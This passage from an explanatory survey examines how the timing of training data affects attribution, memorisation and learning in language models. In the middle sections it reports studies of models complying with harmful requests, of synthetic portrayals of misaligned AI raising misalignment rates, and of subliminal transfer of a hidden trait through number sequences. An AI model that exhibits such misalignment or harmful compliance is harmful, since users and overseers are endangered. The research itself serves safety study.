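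This crossover does not appear at every model size. Among low-scoring examples, it holds for the models with 410 million parameters or more. In the two smaller models, the share of science and computing in the lowest group increases toward the end of training. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. Among high-scoring examples, the trend is in the same direction for the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but not for all six sizes.

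Three runs of the 160-million-parameter PolyPythia model differed only in their initial parameters, and another set of three only in data order. The changes in topics were almost the same across the runs with different initial parameters, and varied somewhat more across those with different data orders. Most of the extra variation came from the lowest-scoring examples in a single run, so this is only weak evidence that order matters more than initialisation. Both factors varied across the 410-million-parameter runs, one of which behaved quite differently from the others, but its training had failed.

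The crossover from literature to science also depends on the measure. Nishida and colleagues scored the same examples with TracIn-style dot products, using validation text on literature, science, computing or hobbies as the target, and the crossover did not appear consistently across the four targets. Text on the target's own topic was strongly over-represented among the top scores early in training, particularly for science, and less so later. Scientific and computing text scored lowest early on when the target was literature or hobbies.

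These results don't show that literature is generally more useful early and science more useful late. If the aim is to predict scientific text, scientific examples can be among the most helpful from early on, even though they align poorly with the overall path to the final model. ArXiv's dominance in the GPT-2 experiment is consistent with this.

### Why the measures disagree about the middle

The toy run from the first section shows how much the measures can differ even without estimation error. It starts at θ = 0 and goes through 4, 4, 2 and 5, and the target is again the number 8.

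| Use | Drop in loss at the update | Effect on the final loss | Reduction in squared distance to θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at update 1 | 24 | 1.625 | 24 |
| 4 at update 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 at update 3 | −10 | −2.5 | −8 |
| 8 at update 4 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 9 |

The first 8 has the highest distance score because it takes the model most of the way to its final position. Later updates would have made up for most of its absence, but not for the absence of the last 8.

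The same can happen in the middle of pretraining. Updates there may move the model a long way toward its final parameters, even though similar text later in training would have moved it in much the same direction. Data value embedding then gives the examples used in those updates low scores, while the distance measure gives them high scores, and both can be right.

Two other differences between the studies widen the gap between their results. Wang and colleagues divided their measure by the learning rate, which lowers the values for the middle of training relative to warmup and the end, but Nishida and colleagues didn't. Measured in tokens, the "middle" of the data value embedding run also falls within the first 1% of a full Pythia run, long before the peak at update 40,000. Nobody has computed both measures on the same run.

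### Different documents at different times

Nearly all of these comparisons are between different examples, because a single pass through the Pile normally uses each document only once. Random shuffling makes the averages comparable, and having an equal number of examples per topic makes the topic results comparable, but neither shows what an early document would have scored near the end of training.

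The GPT-2 run on Wikipedia text is a partial exception because it used the same passages in each of three epochs, so differences in content can't explain a difference between the epochs' average scores. But repetition could, since a passage's first use may score low because the passage is used again later, not just because the first use came early.

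## What happens when the same data are moved to another point in training?

To separate the effect of a text from the effect of its timing, researchers have to train on the same text at different times and compare the results. They can add it to several checkpoints of one run, or train several models that differ only in where the text appears. They can also use the random order of an ordinary run to estimate the average effect of timing.

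A document moved later in training reaches a model that has already learned more, usually at a lower learning rate, and fewer updates remain to overwrite its effect. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish what data contributed in the past from what a change to the data would be worth now. They define the second as depending on the checkpoint, the rest of the data mixture and the amount of training left. The learning rate matters too, because it can reverse the best order for the same data.

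### New facts at three checkpoints

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that no model could have seen the facts before. They then resumed pretraining OLMo, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and mixed the passages into its usual data. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times at intervals of 100 updates, and forty appeared ten times in different wordings. After the last repetition, all three checkpoints were trained for another 1,500 updates on the same ordinary text.

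The measure of learning was the log-probability that the model gave to the final words of a test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from a training passage, some paraphrased it, and some required combining several of its facts. The immediate gain was the highest log-probability in the 50 updates after the model saw the passage, minus the log-probability just before. The 50-update window allows for the optimiser's delayed effect.

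This immediate gain from seeing a new fact was no larger at the later checkpoints, even after more than a trillion further tokens of pretraining. It was clearly larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter version.

The share of the gain that remained then fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so the model lost about as much of the gain between updates 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. The table gives this loss for repeated passages, tested in their exact wording.

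| | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate when training resumed | 0.00028 | 0.00024 | 0.00010 |
| Share of the gain lost per tenfold increase in updates | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| The same, with one constant learning rate for all | 29% | 30% | 35% |

With the original learning rates, the last of the three checkpoints forgot more slowly. But its learning rate was only about a third of the first checkpoint's, and the advantage disappeared when Chang and colleagues gave all three the same constant rate. To save computation, they also cut the batch size in this control from 2,048 sequences to 128. Smaller batches tend to speed up forgetting, but all three checkpoints used the same size, so the comparison between them is still fair.

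Even with the original learning rates, the difference was modest. The fitted lines imply that, 1,500 updates after the last exposure, the model kept about 32% of its gain for the first checkpoint and about 36% for the last. If extended, the lines reach zero after roughly 100 billion and 390 billion tokens, respectively. Those figures are much less certain, because training continued for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure.

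The design gives every fact the same amount of later training. This makes the checkpoints comparable, but it leaves out the main disadvantage of an early document in a real run, which is how much training follows it. A fact that appears 170 billion tokens into OLMo's training is normally followed by more than a trillion further tokens.

### Memory of a text over a whole run

Lesci and colleagues include that later training by taking text from each point in a run and estimating how well the model remembers it at every later checkpoint. They used the public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so they didn't have to train anything. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, comes from econometrics, where researchers use it to estimate the effects of policies that reach different groups at different times.

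Suppose the average loss on a batch falls from 3.00 just before training uses it to 2.90 at a later checkpoint. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the model was improving in general. If the loss on held-out text fell from 3.02 to 2.95 over the same period, the estimated effect of training on the batch is

(3.00 − 2.90) − (3.02 − 2.95) = 0.03.

This assumes that, without the update on the batch, the batch's loss would have fallen as much as the loss on held-out text. Random shuffling makes that reasonable on average. The held-out text can be somewhat easier or harder than the batch, because the method compares only changes in loss.

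Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated each run of 1,000 batches as one group and sampled 100 sequences from it. Their measurement of "instantaneous memorisation" can therefore come up to 1,000 updates after the model trained on a sequence.

Instantaneous memorisation, measured just after the model trained on a group, was stronger early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate. But at the end of the first pass through the data, at update 95,000, memorisation was strongest for the last groups, and for many earlier groups the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes the model memorise new text more strongly but also forget more of the older text, while a low rate does less of both.

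Memory was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The smallest model had no lasting memory of its training text. In the others, a document's remaining effect levelled off about 25,000 updates after the model trained on it, so the effect of an early document doesn't necessarily disappear.

The choice of measure affects these results. Pythia's developers earlier found that position in training made no difference to memorisation, and Lesci and colleagues suspect that the developers used a less sensitive measure and different statistics. When Lesci and colleagues counted only correctly predicted tokens, they missed most of the instantaneous memorisation they had found with log-likelihood in the 410-million-parameter model.

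#### Putting the same texts in different quarters

The Pythia estimates compare different texts that happened to appear at different points in training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) varied when the same texts appeared. It inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions into the training data of 1-billion-parameter models, repeating some up to 256 times. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens. Four models had the insertions in only one quarter of the run, and two had them in only the first or second half.

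When the texts were inserted in the first quarter of training, the finished model hadn't memorised them. Checkpoints saved during the run show that a model can learn such texts and then forget them once they stop appearing. When the texts were inserted in the last quarter, the model memorised more than a model that had seen the same texts spread over the whole run.

The comparison between quarters isolates the effect of position, since the texts and the spacing between copies are alike. The comparison with the evenly spread version is harder to interpret, because packing all the copies into one quarter also makes repetitions about four times as frequent. Frequent repetition may strengthen memory whatever the position, but it can't be enough by itself, since the model forgot the first-quarter texts even though they were packed just as tightly.

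Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training so that the model doesn't reproduce it, and Lesci and colleagues give the same advice. This may work less well for large models, which retain text for longer.

### Specialist data and the learning rate

If the effects of early data fade, it makes sense to put the most valuable data at the end of training. Many developers now follow pretraining with *midtraining*, a stage with a high concentration of mathematics, code or other curated text. However, the learning rate is usually falling by then, and data used at a very low learning rate hardly change the model.

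A version of the toy run shows the trade-off. The model again starts at θ = 0 with a target of 8, but it trains on one 8 and three 0s. The 0s are interchangeable, so only the position of the 8 can vary. The table gives the final target loss for each position.

| Position of the 8 | Learning rate 0.5 throughout | Learning rates 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28.1 | 21.0 |
| Second | 24.5 | 17.9 |
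| Third | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| Last | 8.0 | 25.9 |

At a constant learning rate, the last position is by far the best. When the learning rate falls, the last position becomes the worst and the third is the best, because the 8 still gets a fairly large update there and only one small update follows it.

#### Moving a block of code

Bergsma and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with language models of 610 million parameters. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a code-rich mixture. They divided the run into ten equal segments, put the code mixture in a different segment for each model, and measured the final loss on held-out text from the same mixture. They did this with each of three learning-rate schedules, training 30 models in total.

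With the schedule that cuts the learning rate sharply after 70% of training, the best place for the code was before the cut, even though the loss on new text fell fastest right after the cut. Someone looking at the ordinary loss curve might have concluded that the best data should come after the cut.

Under each of the three schedules, the best segment to put the data in was the one whose ordinary training data the finished model predicted best. So a measurement from one completed run correctly indicated where to put different data in the next. This is encouraging for time-indexed methods, because a score for deleting data doesn't generally show the effect of moving it. But the measurement ranks positions, not individual documents, and it works only weakly for comparing runs with different optimiser settings.

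The same approach helped when Bergsma and colleagues continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model while lowering its learning rate to zero. High-quality data worked better in the middle of this final phase than at its end, at all three peak learning rates they tried.

#### When the best order reverses

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the most direct test of how the learning rate affects timing, with more than 250 runs. The main experiments start from a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. Training continues for another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematical text (2.1, 5.2 or 10 billion tokens).

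The 2.1 billion tokens of mathematics can fill the last tenth of this period, or they can start earlier and be mixed with web text, for example as half of every batch over the last fifth. The total amounts of mathematics and web text are the same either way. The outcome measured is the final loss on mathematical text.

When the learning rate fell steadily throughout the period, introducing the mathematics earlier, mixed with other data, gave a lower final loss. When the rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematics for the end and using it undiluted worked best. Both comparisons used the same data schedules and starting model, so the learning rate must account for the reversal. The reversal occurred with all three amounts of mathematics, and also in a 3-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

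The researchers then looked for the best combination by varying when the learning rate starts to fall. In all 19 sets of runs, the best choice was to keep the rate at its peak when the specialist text first appeared and lower it only during the last 10% to 40% of the period that included this text. This beat both a constant rate and a decline that began as soon as the specialist text did. Their explanation is that a high rate lets the new text change the model substantially, and a short decline at the end reduces the noise from individual batches. The best lengths for the decline stayed the same when they replaced mathematics with code in the larger model.

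They also proved that a similar reversal occurs in a simplified model with quadratic losses. In that model, putting all the specialist data at the end is optimal if the learning rate is constant, but can be suboptimal if the rate falls steeply enough.

In these experiments, starting the mathematics earlier also spreads it over more updates and mixes it with web text, and either change could affect the results. Bergsma and colleagues' blocks of code stay equally concentrated when they are moved, so they better isolate the effect of position. Both sets of experiments lead to the conclusion that specialist data should come late in training, but before the learning rate gets too low.

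A smaller comparison in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also suggests that the learning-rate schedule matters. Some of its models got a larger share of curated text in the last 10% of training. The best average benchmark score, 38.10, came from one of these models, whose learning rate had stayed constant until that point. With a cosine schedule, under which the rate was already low, the extra curated text slightly reduced the score. However, the models given extra curated text also saw more of it overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

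### Safety and alignment data

Developers may also want to choose when a model sees text that affects its behavior. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to make models safer by rewriting harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turning the worst material into conversations with refusals, and marking some harmful text with a warning tag. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced this material at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text, and a fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

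They tested how often each model complied with harmful requests at three points. The first test came right after pretraining, and the second came after *instruction tuning*, which teaches a model to answer requests and here included some safety examples. They ran the third after fine-tuning the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

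They also generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam, their alternative, develops several answers in parallel and drops those in which the model predicts that the warning tag will come next. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

| Tested after | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20% or 60% | Start of training |
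| Instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | Start of training |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | Start of training |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safe behaviour more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world. SafeBeam, however, depends on a reliable link between the warning tag and harmful content, and starting early gives the model longer to learn that link. Consistent with this, a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text more easily using the internal activations of models that started early, especially when the data included the tags.

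However, this experiment changed the amount of safety text as well as its timing. A model that started at 20% trained on the safety text for twice as long as one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety text didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. That rules out the idea that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best. Their error bars for ordinary sampling come from generating answers repeatedly with the same models, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if someone repeated the pretraining. The evidence for a best starting point is therefore fairly weak.

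*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic text that portrays AI systems as aligned or misaligned. The researchers added this text throughout training, only during midtraining, or in a further stage of pretraining after midtraining. Text added late had the largest effect on the models before post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Portrayals of aligned AI made these models less misaligned, and portrayals of misaligned AI made them more so.

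Post-training removed the advantage of adding positive text late. Afterwards, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for models that had seen positive text throughout pretraining and 15.2% for those that had seen it only in the final stage. The gap is small, and the researchers conclude that developers can add such text late and still get most of the benefit. But a test before post-training would have given the wrong impression that adding it late was better.

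### The same numbers for younger and older models

In most of these experiments, we can't tell how much of the timing effect comes from the model's development. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) comes closer to isolating that part. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait.

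They fine-tuned one model, the teacher, to prefer a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned other models, the students, on those numbers. They measured how much more likely a student was to name the animal than a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

The students came from 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M between updates 75,000 and 143,000. With the same late teacher, later students generally acquired a stronger preference, while early students acquired little. Because the students all trained on the same numbers, the difference must come from how each student responded to those numbers.

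Tang and colleagues also swapped the roles and found that numbers from a teacher built on the checkpoint at update 85,000 gave later students a stronger preference than they gave a student from that same checkpoint. The numbers already carried the preference at that stage, but the model wasn't yet very good at learning it from them. A simple formula that multiplies a teacher factor by a student factor, and corrects for how close the two checkpoints are, accounted for about 95% to 98% of the variation between teacher-student pairs.

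This is good evidence that a model's stage of training can change the effect of identical data. It is less clear how far the result extends, because the model is small, the trait is a preference for an animal, and the strongest effects often required long fine-tuning that also damaged the students' general language ability. The students were also trained on the numbers in a separate round of fine-tuning, not during pretraining.

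### Recall, skills and dispositions

These studies measure different outcomes, including log-probabilities, losses and rates of harmful answers, so we can't rank their effects on a single scale. Timing can determine whether a model ends up memorising a text. The best time to teach a skill depends so much on the learning rate that changing its schedule can reverse the ranking of times. The evidence on dispositions is more mixed, and the only gap reported with exact figures after post-training is two percentage points.

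Further training is the main reason early text is harder to recall, so the advantage of late text should shrink if training continues for long enough. For dispositions, the advantage of late data in *Alignment Pretraining* disappeared after post-training, but Sam and colleagues found the clearest differences between starting points after fine-tuning on mathematics. The experiments with code and mathematics measured the loss at the end of the run, so they do not show whether the advantage of teaching a skill at the right time would last through later fine-tuning.

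The model's state differed with timing in every experiment. The table shows what else did.

| Experiment | Learning rate | Amount of later training | Amount of data moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, original learning rates | Different | Same | Same |
| New facts, constant learning rate | Same | Same | Same |
| Ordinary text in Pythia | Different | Different | Same |
| Inserted texts in *Hubble* | Different | Different | Same |
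| Block of code | Different | Different | Same |
| Mathematics, constant learning rate | Same | Different | Same |
| Safety text | Different | Different | Different |
| Number sequences | Same | Same | Same |

Only the experiments with invented facts at a constant learning rate and with number sequences isolate the effect of the model's state, and their results differ. OLMo learned invented facts no better after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion, whereas Pythia-160M became much more responsive to the number sequences between about 160 billion and 300 billion tokens.

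The two tasks may differ because a model can store an invented fact at almost any stage, but may need associations that form only later to learn an animal preference from numbers. Model size could also explain the difference, since Pythia-160M is much smaller than either OLMo model. Chang and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo learned facts erratically at its earliest checkpoint, while the larger one didn't, and they suggest that small models may need more training before they learn facts reliably. Testing both tasks on the same checkpoints of one model would help to separate these explanations.

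## Should credit go to the example or to the example-step pair?

If the same text can have different effects at different points in training, credit could go to the text or to the text at a particular step. Researchers can compute both kinds of score, and the right choice depends mostly on the score's purpose.

### The case for pairs

The simplest argument for crediting example-step pairs comes from the toy run with the examples 8, 4, 0 and 8. Dropping the first 8 raises the final target loss by 1.625 and dropping the last one raises it by 13.5, so a single score for the number 8 can't represent both effects.

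A total can also hide effects with opposite signs. Suppose training uses one example three times, and the TSLOO scores of the uses are +3, +1 and −2. To first order, the example's total score is +2, so reducing its weight by a tenth at all three uses would raise the final loss by about 0.2. Someone who sees only the total would keep the example. But dropping only the third use would lower the final loss by 2, and the two remaining uses would have a combined score of about +4. This reasoning holds only if the scores measure effects on the finished model. If the −2 were local credit, it would show only that the loss rose at that update, and later training might have undone the harm.

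The same example shows why past totals are a poor guide to the next batch. Its total was +4 just before its third use, but using it again did harm. A developer chooses each batch for one step and one version of the model. Pair scores can also be added up to give a score for the example, but they can't be recovered from that total.

### The case for examples

Someone who asks a company to delete a document wants every use of it removed. A licence also covers a document rather than its appearance at a particular training update, so the price has to apply to all of the document's uses.

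Under random shuffling, chance also determines when an example is used, so crediting example-step pairs would give equivalent examples unequal credit. Some evidence of this comes from *federated learning*, in which many data owners, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server typically averages the updates from a few randomly chosen clients. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020) proposed using the Shapley value to divide each round's improvement among that round's clients, then adding up each client's credit over all rounds. This guarantees equal credit to clients that have the same effect in the same round, but not to clients that take part in different rounds.

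In *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) gave two of ten clients identical data. They trained a digit classifier for ten rounds with three random clients per round, and repeated this 50 times. In 65% of the runs, one of the two identical clients got less than half as much credit as the other.

Some of that gap comes from how often each client took part. If every selection earned the same credit, one client would get less than half as much as the other in about 30% of runs, and half or less in about 47%. The rest of the gap probably comes from which rounds the clients joined and which other clients joined with them. In single-epoch pretraining, every document is used once, so chance affects only when it is used and which other documents are used with it.

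To fix this, Fan and colleagues estimate what each client would have contributed in the rounds it missed. They put the contributions in a table with a row for each round and a column for each possible group of clients, and fill in the missing entries by assuming that the rows and columns follow a few common patterns. The method needs at least one round with all the clients. In most trials, it gave the two identical clients more similar scores.

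The equivalent for language models would be to score each document at steps that didn't use it. TracIn-CP already does something like this. It doesn't account for when each document was used, which is a flaw for crediting single uses but useful for giving equal data equal credit.

Paying more for a document because it was used at a good moment rewards nothing the owner could repeat, since the owner didn't choose the moment. One could argue for paying more anyway, because the document did contribute more to the model and payment should follow contribution. Wang and colleagues lean towards this view when they argue that people mostly care about the specific model they deploy. But small owners' pay would then depend most on luck. If timing makes a document's score vary by as much as its average, an owner of one document faces an uncertainty of 100%. For an owner of 10,000 similar documents,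 it is about 1%, provided the effects of timing on each document are independent.

An example-step pair also exists in only one run. After a new shuffle, a different document will be at update 40,000, so a pair's score is useful for the next run only if it reflects a general pattern, such as that the third use of an example usually does harm. Wei and colleagues, who study finished models, therefore treat data order as a nuisance and average over it.

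### The average over data orders

This suggests a definition of an example's value that starts from pairs but doesn't depend on one shuffle:

value(z) = average over data orders of [the sum of the TSLOO scores of z's uses].

The toy run is small enough to average over all 24 orders of its four examples. The table gives the average score of each example at each position.

| Example | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Average |
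|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (each copy) | 2.13 | 2.91 | 4.53 | 8.03 | 4.40 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.29 | −0.42 | −0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.05 | −3.59 | −10.43 | −3.77 |

Both copies of 8 are now worth 4.40, although they scored 1.625 and 13.5 in the original run.

We can also measure how much of the variation in scores comes from timing. The total variance has three parts: differences between the examples' average scores, differences between one example's average scores at different steps, and the variation that remains when the example and step are both fixed. The *timing share* is the second part divided by the total. In the toy run, 56% of the variance comes from the example, 32% from when it is used, and 12% from the order of the other examples. The 56% figure is a version of the *intraclass correlation*, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses in another field to measure how much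 of the variation in repeated scores comes from stable differences between the items.

If the timing share were close to zero in real training, one score per example would be enough for nearly every purpose. A large share would make the choice of unit important, because it would make example-step pairs more informative about a single run but less fair as a basis for payment.

A large timing share makes example-step pairs necessary only if timing affects different examples differently. If late uses of all examples scored higher by the same amount, a single correction for each step would remove the effect, and one score per example would still be enough. The toy run has no such uniform shift. A late position makes the helpful 8 more helpful and the harmful 0 more harmful, and these effects cancel, so the average over the four examples is 1.26 at every update. A plot of average score against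 time would be flat, even though timing accounts for a third of the variance. Published curves of average influence over training therefore can't be used to work out the timing share.

Nobody seems to have measured how much an individual document's influence depends on when it is used in training. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* comes closest. It finds that data order affects the ideal version of TracIn, which depends on the time of use, more than the checkpoint version, which doesn't. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK are inconsistent when the data are reshuffled. However, both papers score whole examples, so they don't separate the effect of an example's own timing from that of the order of the other data. Nishida and colleagues compared one set of pretraining runs that differed only in data order, but they looked at topics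 rather than documents.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) combines different starting parameters with different data orders and uses analysis of variance to separate their effects on validation performance. The same design could be used to study the scores of a few tracked documents placed at chosen steps.

Estimation error would be a problem, though. Vary and colleagues distinguish randomness in training from randomness in the attribution method, such as random compression of gradients. A study would need repeated estimates to separate the two. Even then, the larger errors in early scores could be mistaken for an effect of timing.

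### Adding up the pairs

One compromise is to score every example-step pair and then add up each example's scores across steps, as In-Run Data Shapley and SGD-influence both do. This gives each example a single total and keeps the per-step scores for anyone who wants them.

Even when averaged over data orders, such sums don't match the effect of deletion. If we treat the two eights in the toy run as one example used twice, the order-averaged value is 8.80, but removing both raises the loss by 14.94 on average. To capture the interaction between uses, we would have to measure the effect of removing several uses at once.

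Adding credits across steps also discards the order in which the examples were used. *Simfluence* (2023) models a training run with a simulator in which each batch multiplies the current loss by one learned number and adds another. Suppose the loss is 8, one example halves it and another lowers it by 1. If the halving example comes first, the loss goes from 8 to 4 to 3, so the halving example gets a credit of 4 and the other gets 1. In the other order, the loss goes from 8 to 7 to 3.5, so the halving example gets 3.5 and the other still gets 1. The halving example's credit and the final loss both depend on the order, so no fixed pair of additive scores could reproduce both runs.

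A sum from a single run also doesn't remove luck for a document used once, because the sum is then the score of a single example-step pair. The compromise is therefore weakest in single-epoch language-model pretraining, where people most want to use it.

### The model's state instead of the step number

Update 40,000 can fall near the end of one run and near the start of another, so a step number means little by itself. What affects an example's value is the condition of the model at that point and what will happen to it afterwards. Matlin and colleagues therefore define a *conditional data value*,

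Δ_f(a | θ_t, w, B_t),

which is the change in a measure f caused by a change a to the data, given the current parameters θ_t, the data mixture w and the remaining training budget B_t.

An example's value depends on how much training remains, even if the model and the example stay the same. In the toy run, the model is at θ = 2 before the last 8. If training stops after that update, using the 8 lowers the final loss by 13.5. If one more update on a 4 follows, using the 8 lowers it by only 6.375. Two developers with the same model and document could therefore rightly value the document differently if one of them plans to train for longer.

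Matlin and colleagues use this definition to reject the rule that the most influential past data should get the most weight in future. Data that helped form an ability may be of little further use, and data that had little effect earlier may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. Their paper is an argument about evidence and has no new experiments, but its reasoning fits the small network that learned about living things, where training on "dog" first helped and then hurt predictions for "sparrow".

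A model's full state includes every parameter, so no two runs will share it exactly. To learn anything that applies to other runs, researchers would have to summarise the state with a few measurements, perhaps the loss on related text, the learning rate and the number of tokens left. They could test the summary by comparing a document's value in two models that match on these measurements, even if the models are at different steps. If the values aren't about the same, the summary lacks something important.

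### Shapley values that respect order

The ordinary Data Shapley value averages over every order in which examples could join the training set. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, instead divide the data into ordered groups and keep only the orders in which earlier groups come first. For an example z in group k, let E be all the data in earlier groups and S a subset of the other data in group k. The example's value is the average over S of

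v(E ∪ S ∪ {z}) − v(E ∪ S),

where v is the performance of a model trained on the data in the brackets. As in the ordinary Shapley value, the average is first within each size of subset and then over the sizes. The values in each group add up to the improvement that the group brought when it joined.

The motivation is a data market. Suppose a company copies a dataset and sells a model trained on both versions. The copy adds no information, but ordinary Data Shapley treats identical examples equally, so the copy gets half the credit. If the originals form the first group and the copies the second, the copies get no credit.

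However, "earlier" here refers to the order in which examples receive credit, which may differ from the order of the training updates. Suppose either of two identical documents alone would lower the loss by 10. The asymmetric version gives 10 to the first and nothing to the second, instead of 5 each. In the toy run, by contrast, the second 8 has by far the larger TSLOO score. Giving priority to the first copy makes sense if the second is derived from it or if data arrive in monthly instalments, but not if a random shuffle decided which came first.

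The groups can also be the batches of a real run. If v is the total drop in the target loss after training on the batches in E and then making one update on S, the formula above becomes the one-update game of In-Run Data Shapley. Respecting the order of training in this way therefore leads back to local credit for example-step pairs. It has the same weaknesses, including that it doesn't credit an update that only prepares the model for later data.

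### When the model generates its own data

In *online reinforcement learning*, a model tries actions, receives rewards and updates itself, and the updated model then collects more data. Random shuffling no longer determines when the data is used, because the data wouldn't have existed at another time.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, study this question for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each training example is a record containing the situation, the action, the reward, the probability the current model gave to the action, and two of the system's own estimates. One is the *advantage*, which estimates how much better the action was than the model's usual behaviour in that situation. If the same action occurs in the same situation in a later round, its probability and advantage will usually be different, so it will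 form a different record. The example is therefore already tied to a particular time in training.

The most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantages, such as a positive value for a poor move. The set of records that most strengthened a behaviour also changed during training. In a driving simulator, Hu and colleagues tracked the agent's tendency to slow down when close behind another car. At first, the top records linked slowing down with a positive advantage, whatever the situation. Later, the top records came from situations similar to the target. Near convergence, most scores were close to zero and the pattern could no longer be distinguished from noise.

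These scores cover only one round of training. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the idea to later rounds by asking what would happen if one use of a record were dropped. Dropping it affects the final model through later updates, as in TSLOO, and through the new data that the altered model collects. In a simulated moon landing, some records that looked harmful within their own round were beneficial in the long run. One-round scores also tended to overvalue records from late in an episode.

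Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by removing sets of records and retraining over two rounds, using the altered model to collect new data. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on two simulated walking tasks.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Later updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Later updates and new data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

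Following the effect through later updates helps, but including the new data makes almost no difference. The new data may still matter, because two rounds give the effect little time to grow and correlations of about 0.2 leave most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues say that the effect of new data may dominate in other settings.

They also used the version without the new-data term, which takes less computation, to filter records before retraining. On six standard tasks, filtering reached the same performance as ordinary PPO with 45% to 75% as much data, compared with 53% to 86% for Hu and colleagues' one-round filter. The extra computation made it slower than ordinary training on two of the tasks.

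*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* shows that the two effects can conflict. It compares *replay*, which keeps the later data fixed, with an intervention that lets the altered model collect new data. Even with two rounds and two possible actions, dropping an observation can seem beneficial under replay but be harmful when the later data can change. The paper also proves that replay can't, in general, recover the intervention's effect. Even if we know the effect of the change on every possible sequence of later data, we still don't know how the change alters the probability of each sequence. The gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the model keeps trying both actions reasonably often. This may be why the new-data term was so small in Liu and colleagues' test, although they didn't check that explanation.

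For data of this kind, crediting an example regardless of time is hardly possible. The average over data orders isn't defined either, because we can't move a record from round 50 to round 1. One could instead average over repeated runs, but that would score a type of experience, such as recovering from a near fall, rather than an individual example.

### Matching the unit to the purpose

Defining a score requires choosing a counterfactual as well as a unit, because the effect of removing a document depends on what else may change. Matlin and colleagues recommend matching the unit of attribution to the unit of intervention, and one of their examples shows that a whole document can be too coarse a unit. Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small language model less toxic by removing the most influential documents. Removing the top 10% cut toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half cut it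 by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When they instead discouraged the model from learning particular tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

Debugging a particular model requires assigning credit within the training run that produced it. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averages over retraining runs describe the learning algorithm and can't explain why one particular model behaves as it does. If a model behaves strangely, the cause could be a single use of a document at a bad point in training, even if the document is harmless on average. A developer who identified that use could return to an earlier checkpoint and skip it.

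Choosing a curriculum requires comparing different orders of the training data. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorts documents by influence, and its results suggest that high-scoring documents may just be easier. Such a score doesn't show when a document is most useful. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) proposes that consecutive batches can push a model steadily towards one feature if their gradients agree, while random shuffling makes these pushes cancel. If a curriculum helps in this way, the credit belongs to the sequence, and scoring each example-step pair separately would not show it.

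Many documents usually teach the same thing, so removing any one of them would barely change the model. To explain how an ability arose, it makes more sense to remove or replace a kind of data during part of training and then track the ability over time.

| Purpose | What to credit | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The example, including all its uses and copies | Train without it from the start |
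| Payment | The example | Drop its uses in many runs with different data orders, and average the effects |
| Debugging one model | The example-step pair | Repeat the same run without that use |
| Choosing the next batch | The example, given the model's state and remaining budget | Train on a different candidate now, then continue as planned |
| Designing a curriculum | A kind of data in a given part of the run, or a whole sequence | Train on the same data in a different order |
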